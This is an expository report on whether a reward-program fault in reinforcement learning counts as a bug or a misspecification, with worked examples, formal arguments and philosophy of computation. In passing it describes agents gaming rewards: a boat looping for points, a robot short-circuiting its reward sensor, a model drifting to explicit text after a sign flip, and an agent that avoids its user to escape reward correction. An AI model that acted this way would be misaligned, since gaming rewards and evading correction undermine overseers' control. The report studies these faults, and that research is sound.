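# Why the line between a reward bug and a reward misspecification depends on designer intent

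## Aim, intended rule and reward program

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The agent acts in an *environment*, which may be a physical room, a video game or a simulator with its own physics code. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment changes, and a piece of code called the *reward program* returns a number. Training is divided into *episodes*, such as one attempt to cross a room, and a termination condition determines when each episode ends. A training algorithm uses these rewards to adjust the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. *Optimizer* refers to both the training process and the agent it produces, since both search for behaviour with high reward.

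People write reward programs for a purpose, but that purpose isn't used to compute the reward. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy optimizes the reward as implemented, not the intent its designer imagined. Sometimes the agent finds an *exploit*, behaviour that earns high reward while failing the designer's purpose. In the racing game CoastRunners, for example, a boat went round in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the race (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020). Engineers usually call the fault behind an exploit a bug or a misspecification.

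### Three levels

Suppose a team's *aim* is a robot that walks across a room. The team decides that the reward at each step should equal the forward speed of the robot's torso, which is the *intended rule*. Somebody then writes the code that computes the reward, which is the *reward program*. A *bug* is a mismatch between the reward program and the intended rule, while a *misspecification* is a mismatch between the intended rule and the aim.

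If the programmer picks the wrong entry from a list of velocities, so that the code rewards sideways speed instead of forward speed and the robot learns to shuffle sideways, the fault is a bug. If the code rewards what the team intended, but the robot learns to hurl itself forward and land on its face, the fault is a misspecification because the team chose the wrong rule.

One program can contain both. Correct the list entry in the sideways program and the robot may start to hurl itself forward, because the bug had been hiding the misspecification. The two faults can even cancel. Write $\hat R$ for what the program pays, $R_I$ for what the intended rule would pay, and $R^*$ for what the behaviour is really worth to the designer, assuming for the moment that a number can express it. Then

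$$\hat R - R^* = (\hat R - R_I) + (R_I - R^*)$$

where the first bracket measures the bug and the other the misspecification. Say the designer has no use for speed above 1 metre per second, the intended rule carelessly pays for speed without limit, and a forgotten line of old code caps the payment at 1. At 3 metres per second the program pays 1, the rule would pay 3, and the behaviour is worth 1. The brackets come to −2 and +2, and the total gap is zero. A conscientious colleague who deletes the stray line removes a bug and gets a sprinting robot.

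### The longer chain

Philosophers of computer science use a longer series of levels. Giuseppe Primiero's version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, has six *levels of abstraction*: intention, specification, algorithm, instructions in a high-level programming language, machine code, and execution on a physical processor. Each level sets the standard of correctness for the level below it. In the encyclopedia's example, a phone app, the intention is to rid customers of annoying calls from call centres. A specification might require the app to keep a blacklist of numbers, update it every so many days, check each incoming call against it and block any match. An algorithm meets those requirements, source code expresses the algorithm, a compiler translates the source code into machine code, and the processor runs it.

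Aim, intended rule and reward program shorten this chain. The aim is an intention. The intended rule corresponds to the specification and, if the designer thought that far, the algorithm. The reward program is source code. In the phone app, it would be a bug if a mistyped date kept the list from ever updating, and a misspecification if the list updated on schedule but the call centres changed their numbers every morning.

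Floridi, Fresco and Primiero trace a similar chain in *On malfunctioning software* (2015) for a small program that should compute factorials (the factorial of 3 is 3 × 2 × 1, or 6). One fault they consider is an algorithm that adds where it should multiply. With that change, their program would return 7 when given 3, every time and on any working machine. They write that software like this may work "correctly for the unintended design". They build on the taxonomy of errors in *Miscomputation* (Fresco and Primiero, 2013) and attribute errors of design to the system's producer alone.

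Turing (1950) drew a coarser distinction much earlier. Replying to the complaint that machines cannot make mistakes, he separated errors of functioning from errors of conclusion. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how its designers planned. An error of conclusion can occur only when someone attaches a meaning to the machine's output. For example, a machine with no faults could type "0 = 1", which is false when read as an equation.

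Turing's division between errors of functioning and errors of conclusion does not separate reward bugs from reward misspecifications. Although a reward bug makes a training run depart from its designer's plan, it is not an error of functioning, because no component has failed and the processor executes the faulty line correctly. If a high reward means "this behaviour was good", then a buggy program and a misspecified one both produce false statements on working hardware, which makes both errors of conclusion. An error of functioning would be something like a memory fault that corrupts the reward on its way to the optimizer.

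Later work still puts the two faults in the same category. Buda, Manganini and Primiero's *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (2025) treats the training data, the training engine and the learned model as a single system, because nobody writes a specification for the learned model, whose function emerges from training. Any fault in the data or the engine then counts as a design error of the whole system. A reward program belongs most naturally to the engine, so a wrong sign and an ill-chosen reward would both be design errors. Their account also shows how reinforcement learning differs from the factorial program, in which the faulty code itself produces the faulty output. A faulty reward program only returns numbers, and the damage appears in the policy learned from them.

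### The flipped sign

In 2019 a team at OpenAI used human judgments to fine-tune GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. In one of the tasks that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe, the model received a passage of 32 to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a book and wrote 24 more. The continuation was supposed to be positive and happy. One passage with one continuation made up a whole episode. Human labelers picked the best of four continuations, and the team trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward for a continuation $y$ of a passage $x$ was

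$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the continuation, and $\rho$ is the probability that the original model assigned to it. The last term, on average, penalizes drifting from the original model's English, and $\beta$ sets its weight. In a test run without this penalty, the model produced strings such as "easily easily easily".

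A refactor, which reorganises code without being meant to change what it computes, then flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues note that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the model still favoured natural language. The result they describe is consistent with a program that computed the reward as $-r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi/\rho)$. Negating the whole of $R$ would have turned the penalty into a bonus for gibberish, and flipping the sign of that term again would have turned it back into a penalty.

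The optimizer searched for fluent English that the labelers would rate as low as possible. The team had told labelers to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even when it expressed a positive attitude. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes this incident and suggests that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which would have let any labeler halt the training, could have prevented it.

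This is plainly a bug, because the program computed something other than the intended rule, which is written in the equation above. The instructions to labelers establish which end of the scale was meant to be good, and a refactor should, by definition, leave the results unchanged. Even someone who thinks happy continuations are a foolish aim can see that the sign was wrong, so classifying this as a bug doesn't require an opinion about the aim.

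The same project also produced a different kind of fault. On two summarization tasks, the models trained with 60,000 human labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred the results to human-written reference summaries for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles, but the researchers thought the reference summaries were better. The team had told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. If the intended rule was to reward what these labelers prefer, the program followed it, and the fault is a misspecification.

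That classification is less certain than the one for the flipped sign. The written instructions also asked for a summary that was useful and good in general, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers worked fast by checking mainly for copied text. Someone who takes the instructions as the intended rule could say that the labels, and the reward model trained on them, departed from it, and so call the fault a bug. The code and data are the same on both readings, which differ only in what the designers meant the reward to be.

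### Broad and narrow senses of "misspecification"

Many researchers use "misspecification" for any gap between what a designer wanted and what the system contains. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) defines it as "a mistake made by the designer in implementing the task specification". The paper follows Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, who in 2018 distinguished the ideal specification, which is what the designer intended, from the design specification, which is what the designer implements. Under the paper's definition, a reward function may be misspecified because it contains bugs or because it lacks details that never occurred to the designer, so every reward bug is a misspecification. Krakovna and colleagues extend the term to the choice of training environment, so a robot exploiting a simulator bug also counts as a case of a misspecified task.

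The three-part scheme in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) has no separate category for the intended rule. Rudner and Toner use the example of a robot that should move a mug without breaking anything. The ideal specification describes that wish in full, and the revealed specification is what the robot ends up doing. The design specification comes between them, and they describe it both as what the system incorporates and as "the proxy that the system designer chooses to implement". What the designer chooses and what the system incorporates are usually the same, but in the OpenAI run the team chose a reward with a plus sign and the system contained one with a minus sign.

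Recent papers also often compare only two things. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking as exposing a mismatch between the specified objective and the behaviour its designers intended. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures misspecification as the proxy reward minus the true reward. This is the total gap $\hat R - R^*$, which is zero at every speed for the robot with the forgotten cap.

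*Q-Learning Lab* (2026), which presents a teaching tool, shows how much can be diagnosed without knowing the intended rule. When the reward for falling into a pit is raised to +20, the agent heads for the pit because that is now the best policy. At +5 the agent also heads for the pit, but only because its training has not yet found a better policy. Computing the optimal policy distinguishes these two cases, but it cannot show whether the designer meant −20 and dropped the minus sign or believed the pit was worth visiting.

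The broad sense of "misspecification", which includes all bugs, is reasonable for deciding whether a system is fit to deploy, since the harm depends on the total gap between the aim and the reward program. But it removes a distinction that matters for repair. A programmer can fix a bug by making the code match the intended rule, whereas a misspecification requires the designer to reconsider what to reward. The broad sense still depends on intent, because the ideal specification is defined by what the designer wanted. The rest of this report uses "misspecification" in the narrow sense of a mismatch between the intended rule and the aim.

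### Three claims

The flipped sign suggests a general thesis that "bug" and "misspecification" describe different relations between the code and what its designer meant, a difference the agent could not detect. The thesis combines three claims, and a reader can accept one and reject the next.

- *The optimizer cannot detect the difference.* This concerns the information that reaches the training process. Imagine one team that types a minus sign by accident and another that puts it there on purpose, for bad reasons. If the two programs return the same numbers, the claim is that training on them cannot come out differently on that account.
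- *The difference needs some standard outside the code.* This concerns what makes a program wrong, and it would be true or false even if nobody had ever trained an agent on the program. It says that no inspection of the code alone, however thorough, could establish that the minus sign was an error.
- *That standard is the designer's intent.* There are other candidates, among them the published equation, the instructions to labelers, the needs of users and the ordinary conventions of programming. In the OpenAI case they all agree with what the team had in mind. That is why the case is so clear, and also why it cannot show which of them made the minus sign wrong.

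## Formal argument: the optimizer sees only the reward program

Listing the inputs to a training run is enough to show, without an experiment, that the optimizer cannot distinguish a bug from a misspecification.

The reward program, the environment, the learning algorithm with its settings, and the random seed together determine the trained policy. The seed is a number that fixes every random choice the software makes, such as the network's starting weights and the exploratory actions. *GzDRL* (2026), a paper on a robot simulator built for repeatable training, reports that five runs with the same seed, each 500,000 steps on a hovering task, gave learning curves that coincided, while five runs with different seeds spread widely. On other set-ups, runs with the same seed may match less exactly because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding.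 This variation can be grouped with the seed because neither depends on anyone's intentions.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. The trained policy is a function of the reward program, the environment, the learning algorithm and the seed.
2. The designer's intent is not one of these inputs. It influences which program the designer writes, but the training software never consults it.
3. Two designers who write the same program for different reasons, and use the same environment and algorithm, therefore get the same distribution of agents. If they also use the same seed, they get the same agent.
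4. So nothing in the agent's behaviour can show which of them made a bug.

In symbols, let $\pi$ be the policy, $\hat R$ the reward program, $E$ the environment, $A$ the algorithm and $I$ the designer's intent. Then

$$P(\pi \mid \hat R, E, A, I) = P(\pi \mid \hat R, E, A)$$

and by Bayes' rule

$$P(I \mid \pi, \hat R, E, A) = P(I \mid \hat R, E, A)$$

Someone who already knows the reward program, the environment and the algorithm learns nothing more about the designer's intent by watching the agent. Watching may reveal a good deal to a person who hasn't seen the program, because behaviour is evidence about the program and the program is evidence about intent. For example, an engineer who watches a robot stop just short of its target will suspect a coding mistake, and may well be right. But the suspicion relies on experience with programmers, and reading the code would have supported it just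 as well.

"The same program" here means one that returns the same rewards. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Machines* that reinforcement learning methods usually treat the reward function as a black box. The agent can query it for the reward in the current situation, but has no access to the structures or ideas the programmer used. They propose writing the reward as a small machine with a few internal states and showing it to the learner, which can then learn from less experience. This weakens the black-box assumption but doesn't change the conclusion, because the learner sees the structure of the rule as written, even if the rule was mistyped.

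### A corridor

A robot stands in a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, with a target at cell 5. It starts at cell 0 and has 10 steps, and on each step it can move one cell or stay still. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Each step that ends close enough to the target adds 1, and the code defines "close enough" as `distance <= 1`.

The robot can reach cell 4 on its fourth step. If it stays there, it earns 1 on each of steps 4 to 10 and loses 0.4 for its moves, so its return is 7 − 0.4 = 6.6. If it continues to cell 5, it loses another 0.1 and earns nothing extra, so its return is 6.5. The best policy therefore stops at cell 4. If the line were `distance < 1`, the robot would earn a reward only in cell 5. It would arrive there on step 5, earn 6 and lose 0.5 for its moves, for a return of 5.5.

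Now give the `<=` program to three designers.

| Designer | Aim | Intended rule | Verdict on `<=` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Robot plugs into a charger at cell 5 | `distance < 1` | Bug: she mistyped it |
| Ben | Robot plugs into a charger at cell 5 | `distance <= 1`, because he thinks the cable reaches one cell (it doesn't) | Misspecification |
| Clara | Robot stops beside a person standing at cell 5 | `distance <= 1` | Correct program |

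All three train the same robot, which stops at cell 4. Testing it afterwards in a longer corridor wouldn't distinguish the three cases, because the same policy determines what the robot does there too. But their next steps should differ. Anna needs to delete a character, Ben needs to find out how long the cable is, and Clara has nothing to fix.

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned benchmark that includes a similar case. The researchers will break reinforcement learning agents on purpose and ask a coding agent to repair them. One environment is a grid with large treasures worth 10 and small ones worth 1. In one planned fault, they cut the large treasure's value to 1.5, so that the agent does better by camping beside the small ones. They call this "a pure value-tuning bug". In another, they set the discount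 factor, which controls how much the agent weighs later rewards, to 0.3 instead of 0.99, and they again expect the agent to settle for small treasures. Someone reading the code could tell these two faults apart, but could not tell that 1.5 is a bug. The researchers know that only because the value used to be 10. If a designer had chosen 1.5 from the start, the program and the agent would be the same.

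### True reward and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put the gap between what a designer wants and what an agent receives into the standard mathematics of the field. The standard model, a *Markov decision process*, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward for each state. Their *corrupt reward Markov decision process* adds a *corruption function* $C$. Each state $s$ has a true reward $R^*(s)$, and the corruption function turns it into the observed reward

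$$\hat R(s) = C_s(R^*(s))$$

The agent receives only $\hat R$. A state is corrupt if $C_s$ changes the reward there.

Everitt and colleagues write that a program for evaluating an agent "may contain bugs or misjudgements", and they aim to treat these and several other errors as a single problem. Their examples include the CoastRunners boat, for which $C$ raises the reward along the loop, and a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, $C$ maps every true reward to 1. A function of the same kind also describes an agent that hijacks its own reward channel.

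The model has no place for the intended rule. Leave aside the cost of moving and look at cell 4 in the corridor. For both Anna and Ben it is worth 0 and pays 1, so $C_4(0) = 1$. To separate them one would have to split the corruption function into two steps,

$$C_s(x) = b_s(m_s(x))$$

where $m_s$ takes the true reward to what the intended rule would pay, and $b_s$ takes that to what the program pays. Anna's $m_4$ leaves the 0 alone and her $b_4$ turns it into 1. Ben's $m_4$ turns the 0 into 1 and his $b_4$ leaves it alone. The composite is identical. So even a learner that somehow knew the true reward of every cell, and could work out exactly where the program was wrong, would not know whether it had been trained on a typo or on a bad decision. And where a bug and a misspecification cancel, as with the robot whose forgotten speed cap happened to give the right payments, the model contains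 no corruption at all.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

An ordinary agent maximises the reward it observes. Everitt and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no agent can do well by instead treating that reward as a clue to what the designer wanted.

They measure performance by *regret*: the true reward that an agent forgoes compared with the best policy for the world it is in. The agent doesn't know which world that is, only that it belongs to some class $\mathcal M$, and its worst-case regret is the largest regret it would have in any world of the class. Suppose that rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and that $\mathcal M$ allows every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. Then for any policy $\pi$, any starting state and any number of steps,

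$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M, \pi) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\check\pi} \mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M, \check\pi)$$

The best policy's worst case is at least half as bad as the worst policy's.

The proof pairs each world $\mu$ with an opposite world $\mu^-$, in which the true reward of every state is $1 - R^*(s)$ and the corruption function is $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$. The two reversals undo each other, so the observed reward is the same in both:

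$$C^-_s(1 - R^*(s)) = C_s(R^*(s)) = \hat R(s)$$

The actions also have the same effects in both worlds. Any policy therefore passes through the same states, takes the same actions and collects the same payments with the same probabilities. (The paper's formula for the probability of a history lists the true rewards as well, and those do differ, but the proof only needs the part that the agent observes to match.)

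Let $G$ be the total true reward that a policy can expect over $t$ steps in $\mu$. A step worth $r$ in $\mu$ is worth $1-r$ in $\mu^-$, so the same policy can expect $t - G$ there. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can expect in $\mu$. The highest in $\mu^-$ is then $t - m$, and the policy's regrets in the two worlds add up to

$$(M - G) + \big((t - m) - (t - G)\big) = M - m$$

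$G$ cancels, so the agent's regrets in the two worlds sum to $M - m$ whatever it does, and at least one of them is $(M - m)/2$ or more. $M - m$ is also the regret of the worst possible policy in $\mu$, so choosing the world where $M - m$ is largest gives the theorem. The factor of one half arises because the agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, and the best it can do is split the fixed total regret equally between them.

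The corridor is a small example, again with no penalty for moving. In Clara's world, cells 4 and 5 really are worth 1 and the others 0. In the opposite world, those values are swapped because the designer wants the robot to stay away from that end of the corridor, perhaps because of a staircase. That designer's program rewards exactly the wrong cells, much like OpenAI's run with the flipped sign. Going straight to cell 4 is worth 7 to Clara and 3 to the other designer, while staying at cell 0 is worth 0 to Clara and 10 to the other. Either plan leaves one of them 7 below the best policy for their purposes. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two plans has an expected regret of 3.5 in each world, and no policy has a better worst case.

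Step 3 held for whatever algorithm a team happens to use, but it left open whether a better algorithm could recover the designer's purposes from the rewards. The theorem strengthens the argument by showing that no algorithm can do so when every kind of corruption is allowed.

### Ways around the theorem

Allowing every kind of corruption is a very generous assumption. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since this assumption leaves effectively no connection between observed and true reward. The important questions are how much one has to assume to restore the connection and where that assumption comes from.

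It isn't enough to assume that corruption is rare. In a second theorem they assume that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can move freely between states and stay in any of them, and that states with high true reward are common. An agent that uses Bayesian inference to maximise expected *true* reward can still have long-run regret per step as high as $1 - 1/n$, or 0.9 for ten states, with as few as two corrupt states among $n$ doubtful ones. The agent ends up preferring whichever state looks best on its evidence, but that evidence also fits a world in which that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward of all.

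An agent can do better with assumptions about the shape of the corruption. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) assumes that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between the states, while corrupt states stick out as spikes. In one of the paper's gridworlds, cells give more reward the nearer they are to a goal, but two corners give an observed reward of 11 when their true reward is 6. An agent trained on the observed rewards collected 73 in observed reward but only 48 in true reward. With an algorithm that detects spikes and replaces their rewards, it collected 64, the same as an agent trained on the true rewards, although it needed 57,000 episodes compared with 31,410.

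The algorithm works without labels for the corrupt cells, but its smoothness assumption is an assumption about what the designer wants. If a designer had put the 11 in the corner on purpose, the algorithm would still have removed it. In the corridor it would remove nothing, because neighbouring cells are one step apart and their rewards never differ by more than 1.

Random errors are easier still to live with. Many developers now train language models with an automatic checker that pays 1 for a response it accepts and 0 for one it rejects, and Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of what happens when the checker is wrong. Let $\rho^+$ be the rate at which it accepts bad responses and $\rho^-$ the rate at which it rejects good ones. If the errors are otherwise random, they scale the learning signal by

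$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Theory predicts slower learning when $J$ is positive, no learning when it is zero, and collapse when it is negative, and experiments on code generation match these predictions. Training can tolerate many wrong rewards. In one of the surveyed studies, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and their model reached 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards.

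Opposite worlds remain possible in this milder setting, though. Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" on all responses turns $J$ into $-J$ but changes no rewards, so a learner cannot find the sign of $J$ from its rewards. Researchers supply the sign by assuming that good responses pass more often than bad ones. They also decide what counts as good. Gupta and Joshi define the true reward as the one the designer intends, and remark that this "is already a choice": if the designer cares about valid reasoning, passing a correct answer reached by faulty steps is a checker error.

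The survey also identifies a difference between faults that does affect training: whether the policy can learn to trigger the error. In arithmetic tasks, Egashira and colleagues gave a checker a systematic error triggered by the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a sound checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. This difference does not separate bugs from misspecifications, since typos and poor decisions can both produce errors that the policy can learn to trigger and errors that it can't.

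Another solution is to give the agent more evidence. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so the only evidence about a corrupt state comes from the state itself. Everitt and colleagues define *decoupled* reinforcement learning, in which an agent in one state can also learn the rewards of others, for instance from stories or from a supervisor's evaluations. Suppose there are two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. An ordinary agent that observes 0 in one and 1 in the other can rule out only one of the four possible true reward functions. A decoupled agent that gets the same report about both states from each of them can rule out all but one. More generally, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, an agent can learn the true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from some state known to be safe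 or from more than $2q$ states, in which case a majority vote must be right.

This escape works because a second channel carries information about what the designer wants. If the same error affects every channel, the impossibility returns, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. If asked whether cell 4 in the corridor is good enough, Anna will say no, which exposes the typo. Ben will say yes because he still believes in his cable, so his mistake affects both channels. With these answers, a learner could tell Anna from Ben, which it couldn't do from its rewards alone, but it still couldn't tell Ben from Clara.

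Inferring what people want from their behaviour, instead of asking them, has a related problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because for any reasonable account of a person there is another of about the same complexity, with the opposite reward function and a planner that reverses it. Choosing between the two accounts requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply.

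Typing a line of code is behaviour too. A designer who typed `<=` may have meant `<` and made a slip, or may have meant `<=`. People often choose correctly between these explanations, but they rely on assumptions about which slips are common and which rules a sensible designer might want.

### Failing to learn and learning a bad reward

In the pit experiment from *Q-Learning Lab*, computing the optimal policy separated an agent that had failed to learn from one that had optimised its reward correctly. That diagnosis needs no knowledge of intent, and the numbers are small enough to check by hand. An agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid with a goal worth 10 in the opposite corner. Each step that doesn't end the episode costs 0.1, and a reward shrinks by a factor of 0.95 for every step the agent has to wait for it. The goal is eight steps away, which makes it worth 6.38 at the start.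 The nearest pit is four steps away. If falling into a pit pays $P$, that route is worth

$$0.857P - 0.285$$

and it beats the goal only when $P$ exceeds 7.774.

With $P$ at +5, the pit route is worth about 4.0, well below 6.38, yet the agent learned to enter a pit in all ten runs. The pit is closer and ends the episode, so the agent rarely gets far enough to discover what the goal is worth. With $P$ at +20, the pit route is worth 16.86, and the agent again learned to enter a pit in all ten runs, which was now the optimal behavior. The paper reports that the +5 case was first misread as reward hacking, and that calculating the optimal policy corrected the mistake.

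That calculation uses only the reward program and the environment, so anyone can do it, at least in a grid this small, without asking what the designer meant. But it does not establish that the reward was bad. Although *Q-Learning Lab* classifies the +20 case as genuine reward misspecification, the accompanying lesson plan has students raise the pit reward to +20 to see what happens. A student who follows the plan types the number they meant to type and gets the agent they hoped to see, so for that student the program is correct, as `<=` is for Clara.

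A robot can also fall short of learning its task and still do what the designer wanted. In the corridor, a robot that walks on to cell 5 earns 6.5 when it could have earned 6.6. It hasn't quite learned its task by the standard of the optimal policy, but it is the only robot that would please Anna and Ben. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward, and this is one reason to do so. Somebody first has to decide what the real task is.

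### Limits of the argument

The argument shows that the optimizer behaves the same whether a flaw in the reward program is a bug or a misspecification. The difference can still be real, because many facts about a program do not affect what it computes. For example, a training run is the same whether a team wrote its reward program or copied it from a competitor, but a court could still establish which happened.

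The argument also covers only a single run with a fixed program, and real projects involve many runs. The designer's intent can affect what the agent learns by leading to a change in the reward program. After the first robot stops at cell 4, Anna corrects her typo and Ben measures his cable, and from then on their robots differ from Clara's. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) includes this influence in its diagrams. The intended reward function can affect later versions of the implemented one, because the user may update it while the agent is running. In one example, the program wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds until the agent walks past its user, who corrects the error. Such an agent can get more observed reward by avoiding the user.

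Finally, step 2 assumes that the learner gets no information about intent by another route. Designers can provide such a route deliberately, as in inverse reward design, where the agent treats the written reward as evidence about the aim instead of as the aim itself. They can also provide one unintentionally. A language model trained on large amounts of human writing and code may be able to guess from a comment or a variable name that `<=` was a slip, in which case two runs with identical rewards need not have identical inputs.

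## Philosophical argument: what makes a program wrong

A slip is code that departs from what the programmer intended. The line `distance <= 1` doesn't contain that intention, though a comment beside it can suggest a slip. In the corridor example, the same line was a typo for Anna, a bad decision for Ben and exactly right for Clara.

### Correct with respect to what

Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, begins with a definition: $z$ is the greatest common divisor of $x$ and $y$ if it divides both and no larger number does. By itself this is mathematics, and it isn't about any program. It becomes a specification when somebody gives it authority over a program, such as a few lines of code that return 6 when given 12 and 18. Write $P(x,y,z)$ for "the program returns $z$ when given $x$ and $y$". The program is correct if, for all numbers,

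$$P(x,y,z) \rightarrow \mathrm{Gcd}(x,y,z)$$

Now suppose that someone finds the same program scribbled on a piece of paper, in a language they don't know. They get it running, try some inputs and guess that it computes greatest common divisors. Their guess has the same wording as the specification and can be tested with the same formula, but it is a theory of the program. If the program returns 4 for 12 and 18, they will revise their theory, whereas someone working from the specification will change the program. In earlier work, Turner wrote that something is a specification when it is "given correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". *A Logical Framework to Model Software Development by Multiple Agents* (Pitsiladis and Stefaneas, 2022) adopts this phrase for its own account.

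Suppose that Anna's file contains the comment "pays 1 in the target cell only". If Anna wrote the comment before the code, `<=` is the mistake, but if a new colleague added it last week after skimming the file, the comment is the mistake. The file could be identical in both cases, so even a careful reading would not show which one to correct. The file's history might show this, but it is a record of what people did.

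Computer scientists make the same point with less philosophy. Lampson (2021), in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*, calls code correct if the specification allows everything a client can see it do. He says the question of correctness makes no sense without a specification, and quotes the security researcher Gary McGraw: "Without a specification, a system cannot be wrong, it can only be surprising."

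In *Meanings as programs*, Meyer and Weber (2025) define correctness as a relation, so nothing in their theory is correct on its own. They represent both programs and specifications as a set of acceptable starting states together with a relation between starting states and permitted results. One such object is *correct for* another if, from every starting state the second accepts, the first can produce a result and never produces one that the second rules out.

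Even faults that seem to need no outside standard can depend on somebody's choice. Meyer and Weber call a program "buggy", in a narrow technical sense, if it has no result for some starting state that it is supposed to accept. For example, a square-root program is buggy if it accepts negative numbers but works only with real numbers. One can find this fault by examining the program alone, but only because Meyer and Weber count the list of acceptable inputs as part of the program, and somebody chose that list. Similarly, a reward program that crashes whenever the robot falls over is faulty if the team wanted a reward for every posture. If they wanted a fall to end the run and didn't mind how, the program works as intended.

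If a program set its own standard of correctness, it could never be wrong. Turner (2013), in *Programming Languages as Technical Artifacts*, considers a similar proposal, that an instruction means whatever the machine physically does when it executes it. Then 13 × 74 would be 16 on any machine that output 16, and no machine could miscalculate. In the same way, every reward program, including OpenAI's program with the flipped sign, perfectly implements the rule "give whatever reward this program gives".

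### When the code is the only statement of the objective

If a team records its intended reward rule only as code, a reviewer has no separate description to compare the code with. The reviewer can still check that the program runs and returns plausible numbers, but has to ask the people who wrote it whether it rewards the right things.

The reward program is itself a standard for the agent. If the robot in the corridor gives up at cell 2, the team will blame the training and leave the program alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar point by Duncan about ordinary software, that a program is a specification for the machine that runs it and must also satisfy a specification of its own. So an engineer who sees strange behaviour has to check both the agent and the program. Comparing the agent with the optimal policy, as in the pit experiment, checks the agent against the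 program. The program has to be checked against its own specification, which in this situation exists only in people's heads.

An anecdote in Rapaport's *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs* (2019) shows why gaps in instructions are riskier for a machine than for a person. Rapaport's wife had opened a restaurant and gave him detailed written instructions for the morning's paperwork and banking. The instructions had gaps, and he needed to know what the steps were for in order to fill them. He could ask his wife, but he observes that a machine can't ask, so its instructions have to be complete. A reward program is always complete in one sense, because it returns a number for every situation it can process, including those its designer never thought about. Training therefore continues when it reaches a gap, and nobody asks the designer what the reward is for.

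### Plus and quus

Even if the designer is available to answer, there may be no answer to give. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person says 125. A sceptic then asks what makes 125 the right answer, given what the person has meant by "plus" until now. Perhaps they meant another function, *quus*:

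$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum the person has ever done fits both functions, and so do their past thoughts, since they never thought about 68 and 57. If they say that they were following a general rule, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting the combined heap, the sceptic asks what they meant by "counting". The sceptic's complaint goes beyond a lack of evidence. Kripke writes that even an omniscient God could not find, anywhere in the person's mental history, the fact that they meant plus.

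In a passage that Turner quotes at length, Kripke argues that building an adding machine would not settle whether someone meant addition or quus, because real machines go wrong when wires melt or gears slip. If the machine prints 5, it may have broken down, or it may be computing quus correctly, depending on the program its designer meant it to follow. A programmer might even have planned to use the melting wires, so a machine that is malfunctioning for someone else "is behaving perfectly for him". For the same reason, reward code cannot by itself show what its designer meant, since the code is the thing in doubt.

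Kripke's passage about machines relies on the designer's intent to decide what counts as a malfunction, but his argument about quus suggests that nothing in the designer's mind settles the cases the designer never considered.

Suppose a team intended to reward the forward speed of a robot's torso, and in every run they imagined, the robot faced the far wall. Their code measures speed in the direction the robot is facing. During training, the robot turns round and walks out through the door behind it, collecting full reward as it goes. Everything the team said and thought before the run fits two readings of "forward". If it meant towards the far wall, the code departs from the intended rule and the fault is a bug. If it meant the way the robot faces, the code follows the rule, but the rule was a poor choice and the fault is a misspecification.

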